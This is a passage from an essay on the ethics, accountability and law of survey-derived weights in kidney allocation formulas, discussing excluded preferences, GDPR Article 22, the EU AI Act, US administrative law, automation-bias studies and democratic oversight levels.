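Drinking has the clearest legal history. Oregon's list would have covered liver transplants for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), but not if alcohol had caused it. HHS found no medical basis for the difference and suggested that Oregon could follow Medicare, which covered transplants for alcohol-related cirrhosis if patients had enough support to get through rehabilitation. Federal regulations now bar health facilities that receive HHS funding from discriminating in treatment against people because of an alcohol use disorder. Not every heavy drinker has such a disorder, so a kidney policy could penalise some drinkers without clearly breaking this rule.

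The moral argument depends on why respondents give drinkers lower priority. They may expect the new kidney to fail sooner, or they may think drinkers deserve it less. Freedman and colleagues' respondents saw each patient's age, drinking and general health, but not how long each would live with a transplant, so their answers could reflect either reason. A survey that also stated the life-years gained would help separate the two. If each life-year had a weight of 0.08 and heavy drinking a weight of −0.9, a drinker who would gain 20 years would rank below a non-drinker who would gain 10, because the extra 10 years would add only 0.8. If the estimate of 20 years already accounted for the drinking, the penalty would probably reflect mostly blame.

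Much the same is true of obesity. If a patient's weight makes surgery riskier, doctors can estimate that risk and include it in the expected benefit. Any further penalty would punish people for a condition that is partly genetic and often linked to poverty. A survey profile that only calls a patient "obese" also does not show how hard that patient has tried, so it cannot be used to give careful patients credit for years of effort, which someone who believes in personal responsibility might think is only fair.

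Dependants are a harder case, because a child who loses a parent suffers a real harm, and respondents can count that harm without being hostile to anyone. The argument for excluding dependants is that a hospital should treat its patients as equals and should not value a childless patient's life less because fewer people rely on them. Counting dependants would also disadvantage people whose illness or disability had kept them from having children. A defender of counting them could reply that treating patients equally in this way ignores the harm to their children and anyone else who relies on them.

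Punishing past crimes is the job of courts. If a criminal record counted against a patient who has served his sentence, he would face a second penalty, possibly death, that no judge imposed and that he could not appeal. Arrest and conviction rates also depend on whom the police choose to watch. People who would still count a murder conviction may sincerely believe, without being vindictive, that when two people need one kidney, the one who has killed somebody has a weaker claim.

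All these exclusions can be criticised for replacing the public's values with the designer's. The objection has some force in the kidney research. When Freedman and colleagues asked people what a kidney policy ought to consider, health behaviour was one of the three kinds of fact they chose most often, and they were answering about the policy itself rather than reacting instinctively to a pair of patients. Removing drinking would also give more influence to age, which Germany's rule for cars treats as just as unacceptable. But keeping every trait that respondents mention is not neutral either, because the designer must still choose to do so.

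### Preferences or norms

The economist John Harsanyi wanted social decisions to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that the reason to satisfy other people's preferences is goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot require us to help him hurt another. He also wanted to correct for mistaken preferences by counting what people would prefer if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully.

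His exclusion works well for the bus passengers who dislike wheelchair users. It works less well for people who would give kidney patients with criminal records lower priority, because it depends on motives. They could make that choice out of malice or a sincere view of justice, and the fitted weight would be the same.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers align an AI system with norms suited to its social role rather than with preferences. A system with a narrow task would follow standards for that task, while a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something like this. The people who compare a chatbot's answers during training are usually applying a standard such as harmlessness, not saying which answer they would enjoy, and the system learns that standard from their choices.

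For kidneys, this would mean that researchers ask what a fair allocator should do, and officials treat the replies as evidence that could be mistaken. If most respondents gave drinkers lower priority, officials could ask whether this revealed something about fairness or only a common prejudice. The health economists Wolf Rogowski and Jürgen John take a related view of health care rationing. They argue that people's preferences alone are a poor basis for deciding what to cover, and that surveys should seek judgements about fair rules, formed under conditions that give everyone's preferences equal consideration.

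The democratic reply is that somebody must still choose the norms. According to the Stanford slides, "community standards" may be the standards of whichever group is dominant. In Oregon, the choice moved from the public to officials. Since 2008, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), the state's commission has scored treatments on criteria such as how much they improve health, how much suffering the condition causes and how vulnerable the affected patients are. It then multiplies the total by a weight for the type of care, which is 100 for maternity care and 5 for conditions that clear up by themselves. These criteria seem more defensible than the telephone ratings, but the scores and weights are still value judgements, and residents who disagree with them have less say than those surveyed by telephone in 1990.

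This reply is weakest where a filter comes from legislation. Elected representatives passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, so officials who enforce it are not imposing their private values. A survey of 289 people has much less democratic authority than an act of Congress. A law against discrimination would also achieve little if a majority's prejudice could override it.

Designers have no such backing when they exclude dependants, or drinking that falls short of a disorder, from consideration. They could ask a citizens' assembly whether a kidney policy should consider a patient's children at all, and let members hear from childless patients and from parents before they answer. The assembly's answer would be a better basis for a norm than a weight inferred from quick choices between strangers. But an assembly can be prejudiced too, so the legal limits would still have to apply to its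 decision.

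## Who answers for the decision

Legal limits keep some preferences out of a kidney formula, but someone still has to set weights for the remaining facts. Suppose a health authority adopts the formula from the earlier example, with survey-derived weights of 0.08 for each life-year gained and 0.10 for each year waited. Patient A, who would gain 20 years and has waited 3, scores 1.9. Patient B, who would gain 10 years and has waited 8, scores 1.6. The authority gives the kidney to A, and B asks for an explanation.

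### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In B's case, the actor might be the health authority, and the forum might be a court, a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, ombudsmen usually cannot punish anyone, but a parliament that reads their findings can put pressure on a minister.

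Bovens' definition does not require the forum to include the people affected. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that those who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party to the relationship between actor and forum, because people outside the forum often struggle to get harmful systems changed.

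Several related ideas are easy to confuse with accountability:

- Transparency makes information available. The authority could post its formula online without anyone having to answer B's questions about it.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as one part of accountability, but an insurer could compensate B's family without anyone justifying the ranking.
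- Legitimacy concerns whether the authority had the right to decide. A legislature may have given it that right, and it could still refuse to explain itself.

Bovens also distinguishes participation, in which people give their views before a decision, from accountability, in which an actor gives an account afterwards. Even a good public survey is therefore participation rather than accountability. Vineis and colleagues say their system of stakeholder models improves accountability, but by Bovens' definition it mostly adds participation and transparency. It may not fully add even those, since the models can learn from "synthesized" preferences that no stakeholder expressed.

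### What the authority could tell the patient

If B asks why a year of waiting counts for 0.10, the accurate answer is that this weight, together with the 0.08, best fits the survey answers. That explains where the number came from but gives her no reason to accept it. A committee member who had chosen the same weight might have given her a reason she could argue with, such as that long waits are unfair but nobody should lose ten years of life to correct them.

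The authority could add that the public wants this ranking. In a democracy that carries some weight, but it justifies the ranking only if the respondents represented the public, they understood that their answers would become a rule, and the public is entitled to settle the matter.

B would also have trouble finding the right person to ask. The respondents compared fictional patients and had never heard of her. A survey designer chose which facts to include, a modeller chose a linear formula, and a supplier may have written the software that estimated her life-years. Bachmann and colleagues identify further choices, including whether to build a system at all and what goal to train it for. Each person made only part of the decision, and the official signed it without changing anything.

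The simplest solution is to make whoever adopts the formula answer for all of it. The official would then have to demand explanations from the supplier and the modeller before signing. The American lung score comes closer to this than B's authority does, because a named board voted to change the weights in 2025 and had to defend its vote.

Surveys usually promise anonymity, so nobody can question the respondents. B cannot ask them whether they had thought about what eight years of dialysis is like. Voters do not have to explain themselves either, but they elect representatives who do, whereas survey respondents only supply a number.

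The formula also stays the same when people's views change. A and B would tie if the weight on waiting were 0.16. Suppose a scandal about neglected patients changed public opinion, and a new survey gave a weight of 0.18. B would come first under that weight, but the authority would keep ranking her second until somebody refitted the model.

The American Society of Transplantation raised this problem in 2021, when the US transplant network was developing its new scores. It asked how the network would change a weight once a score was in use, and whether the change would have to go through the twice-yearly public comment cycle or people could respond some other way. When the network gave efficiency more weight in the lung score in 2026, the public could comment only after the change had taken effect.

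### European law on automated decisions

If B lived in the European Union, her first recourse would be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter when the decision uses health data, as B's does.

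The authority might reply that a doctor approves every allocation, so the decision is not solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the agency could say it had only given advice, while the lender could not explain the score.

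By the same reasoning, a kidney ranking that doctors almost always follow could fall under Article 22 even if the authority calls it advisory. The ruling was about credit, so a court would have to extend it to organ allocation. But the ruling gives any authority that uses a preference model a good reason to record how often its staff depart from the model's advice.

The court said more about explanations in February 2025, in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the assessor had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy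 must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

B could learn from such an explanation that she would have tied with A if she had waited 11 years, or if doctors had expected her to gain 13.75 life-years instead of 10. This could help her if the authority had counted only from the day she joined the list and she had already been on dialysis for four years. She could then argue that her true wait was 12 years, which would put her first. But she would not learn why waiting counts for so little, because the right covers how the authority used her data, not whether its values were sound.

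Article 22 also protects only people who are the subject of a decision. It would do little for residents whose opinions a council simulated before building a bus lane.

Article 22 may yet change. The European Commission proposed amending it in 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that member states appeared to have removed the amendment from their own draft. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The current Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a text.

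### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

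| Type of high-risk system | Oversight duties start |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency patient triage and access to essential public services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use when the rules started | 2 August 2030 |

The last date applies to systems whose design does not change significantly. A public hospital that installed a triage model in early 2027 could therefore have more than three years to comply.

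It is uncertain whether the kidney formula would count as high-risk. It arguably controls access to an essential service, but the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes rules written entirely by people. Whether the Act covers a given set of weights might therefore depend on whether a computer learned them from a survey or a committee chose them, even though B would be in the same position either way.

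Article 86 could help her more directly. It lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation decides "on the basis of the output", even if a person signs the decision.

The start date of this right is not entirely clear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, written before lawmakers postponed part of the Act, gives 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date did not change, and Article 86 is not in the postponed part. But the rules that define a high-risk system are, so if B asked for an explanation today, the authority could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

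### Reasons from American agencies

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but its agencies have an older duty to give reasons, whether or not they use a computer. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that denies a written request must usually state its grounds briefly. Courts can also overturn arbitrary decisions. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply new ones later.

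An agency that adopted B's formula would therefore need to explain in advance why a survey of these people was a sound basis for the weights, and to answer serious objections. Saying that the model produced 0.10 would probably not be enough. This goes further than European data law in requiring the agency to defend the rule itself, but it offers less to an individual patient who wants to know about her own ranking.

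People have stronger rights when the law entitles them to a benefit. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho had violated the constitutional right to due process by using an unreliable formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. B would find it harder to win such a case, because no patient is entitled to a particular kidney.

The transplant network is a more complicated case because it is a private body working under federal contract. Federal regulations let anyone send criticism of its policies to the health secretary, who can direct the network to revise them. This process can work quickly. In November 2017, a 21-year-old New Yorker who needed a lung transplant sued the government over a rule that offered lungs first to patients in the donor's local area. Within days, the network replaced the local areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor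 hospital.

### Whether human oversight works

The AI Act and most proposals for preference models rely on a person who can reject bad advice. Experiments with clinicians suggest that many people do not reject it often enough.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from short case descriptions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also showed which parts of an X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that the explanations helped clinicians notice the bias.

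Experience offers some protection against bad advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45% when it was wrong.

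Officials do not necessarily trust a computer more than a colleague. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is reassuring about algorithms in particular, but it does not show that officials examine either kind of advice carefully.

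Relying on AI may also erode the skills that oversight requires. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

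As the Singapore study of resuscitation choices showed, people can give way to a model's advice even about their own preferences.

Most of these experiments used cases with a correct answer, which makes oversight easier. A doctor reviewing B's ranking could notice a wrong dialysis date or an implausible estimate of her life-years. But the doctor can't use a test result to show that 0.10 is the wrong weight. If he thinks it is too low and moves B up, he replaces the surveyed values with his own, and the next patient's place may depend on which doctor is on duty. Individual clinicians are therefore well placed to check the facts in a formula, but a body that can change the weights for everyone needs to review them.

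People can also override a formula too freely. The rise in lungs allocated out of sequence after 2023 shows that publishing a score does not guarantee people will follow it.

### Whether a published formula is easier to challenge

Defenders of preference models can accept all this and still argue that leaving the decision to an official's private judgment is worse. The official may care too little about waiting time, dislike heavy drinkers or favour articulate patients without anyone finding out. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) makes the related point that many systems without computers raise the same accountability problems. With a published formula, anyone can at least see the weights and calculate their effects.

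Federal officials could use Oregon's own figures to see how much the survey had affected its list of treatments, which they could not have done if the list had come from a committee's private opinions. Anyone with the formulas for the lung score can work out how the 2026 change affected long journeys. The New York patient's lawsuit also depended on having a written rule to challenge.

But these advantages come from writing the rule down, and a committee could do that without a survey. Its members could publish a weight of 0.10 and say why they chose it. B could then test the formula in the same way, and the members would have to defend the number. If the weights come from a survey, critics can still calculate their effects, but officials have an extra way to avoid the argument, by saying they only followed the public.

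The defence is also much stronger for a short formula than for a large model. B can check two weights by hand, but she would learn almost nothing from the billions of parameters in a fine-tuned language model, even if they were published. So the argument supports published, readable rules over unexplained discretion, but it doesn't particularly support learned preferences. A survey can still improve such a rule by showing a committee that its priorities are unusual.

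### Advice, reasons and appeals

Restricting a model to advisory use is the most common remedy, but the experiments suggest that it is too weak on its own. An authority could strengthen it by asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the model's output and occasionally testing them with deliberately wrong inputs. If reviewers almost never disagree with the model, the authority should treat the model as the decision-maker and apply the stricter safeguards this requires.

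Written reasons address the first gap that B encountered. The body that adopts the weights should justify each one in its own name, including any difference from the survey results. For example, it could say that respondents gave waiting a weight of 0.10 and that it raised this to 0.12 because some hospitals refer patients late. Staff who depart from the ranking in a particular case should record why, so that a reviewer can tell a sensible exception from favouritism. *Accountability Capture* (2025) notes that any kind of record can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. A log would not help with this if nobody had the power to inspect it.

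Some of the evidence, such as respondents' individual answers or other patients' medical details, cannot be public. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* argues that auditors can then hold the authority to account on the public's behalf. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the auditors publish their conclusions and the authority has to respond.

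An appeal can correct mistakes about a patient, such as B's missing years of dialysis, but it is a poor way to challenge the weight given to a factor such as waiting time. If a panel agreed that waiting should count for more and moved only B up the list, it would treat her better than other patients with the same complaint, and A would lose the kidney without a hearing. Complaints about weights should go to the body that sets them for everyone, with a deadline for its reply. B may die before the answer can help her, which is a serious limit on any process that begins after the decision.

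Simulated opinions need a similar safeguard. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) argues that communities should be able to see, contest and correct the way a model represents them. It also describes a test by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, that checks whether a model predicts the full spread of a group's answers or only the typical one. A council could publish such results for each neighbourhood, but there is no agreed standard for how accurate a simulation must be before officials may rely on it. However accurate a simulation is, eWEEK is right that it should not replace a legally required consultation.

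### Weights that expire

An expiry date deals with the problem of changing views. If the authority's weights lapsed after two years, it would have to defend them again or replace them. The 2026 change to the American lung score has this kind of expiry date.

In its 2021 comments on the kidney and pancreas scores, the American Society of Transplantation also asked for checks that did not depend on an expiry date. It wanted simulations showing which groups would gain and which would lose, followed by rapid reviews of the results. It also wanted the network to be willing to drop models that failed in practice. Unlike a new survey, these checks could reveal that a weight was causing unintended harm.

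Because people don't always answer the same way, a new survey would produce somewhat different weights even if nobody had changed their mind. If the authority updated its formula after every survey, some patients would move up or down the ranking because of noise. It should decide in advance how large a change in the weights has to be before it updates the formula. It could also publish the weights at which typical rankings would reverse, such as 0.16, where B ties with A.

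Someone also has to decide what happens when the weights expire. If the authority can renew them without giving reasons, the expiry date means little, but if they lapse with no replacement, doctors will have to improvise. A sensible default would keep the old weights for a few months while requiring a public vote on their replacement.

### How much authority a process has earned

These remedies leave open how far the authority should be free to reject what the public wants. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) offer a scale for describing this, the Democracy Levels framework. They designed it for organisations that develop or regulate AI, but it also fits a health authority. The table applies its six levels to the kidney weights.

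| Level | What happens to the kidney weights |
|---|---|
| L0 | The authority sets them alone. |
| L1 | A public process makes recommendations, which the authority interprets as it likes. |
| L2 | The process produces exact weights, which take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them under rules set in advance. |
| L3 | The weights are binding and the authority has no veto. |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically, for instance whenever deaths on the waiting list pass a set number. |
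| L5 | Public bodies also decide when and how such processes take place. |

The levels measure how much power the authority has given up. Ovadya and colleagues use separate criteria to judge whether the process is good enough to hold that power. They ask whether participants represent the population, know the relevant facts and have time to think, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can understand it. A process can reach a high level without meeting all of these criteria. For example, they place Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, although Meta did not design the board to be representative. Moving up the levels too soon can bind an organisation to a bad decision.

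The 2020 lung exercise was at L1, because the committee could do as it liked with the ratings. That seems to be as much authority as the ratings should have had, given how small and quick the exercise was. A citizens' assembly that met for several weekends and heard from patients might justify L2, but a model's prediction of what such an assembly would say would not, since nobody would have heard the evidence or discussed it.

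Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision greatly affects people who cannot opt out of it. Transplant patients fit that description. But more public power does not always mean more accountability. At L3, the official could tell B, "I had no choice," and the assembly members would have gone home. Ovadya and colleagues partly address this by calling for outside watchdogs that can hold an authority to its promises, but a watchdog could confirm that the official had followed the assembly and still not get B a reason.

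Decisions like B's are therefore probably best kept at L2. The public would have real influence, because its weights would take effect unless the authority gave reasons for changing them. The authority could still say no, so B could ask it why it had not.
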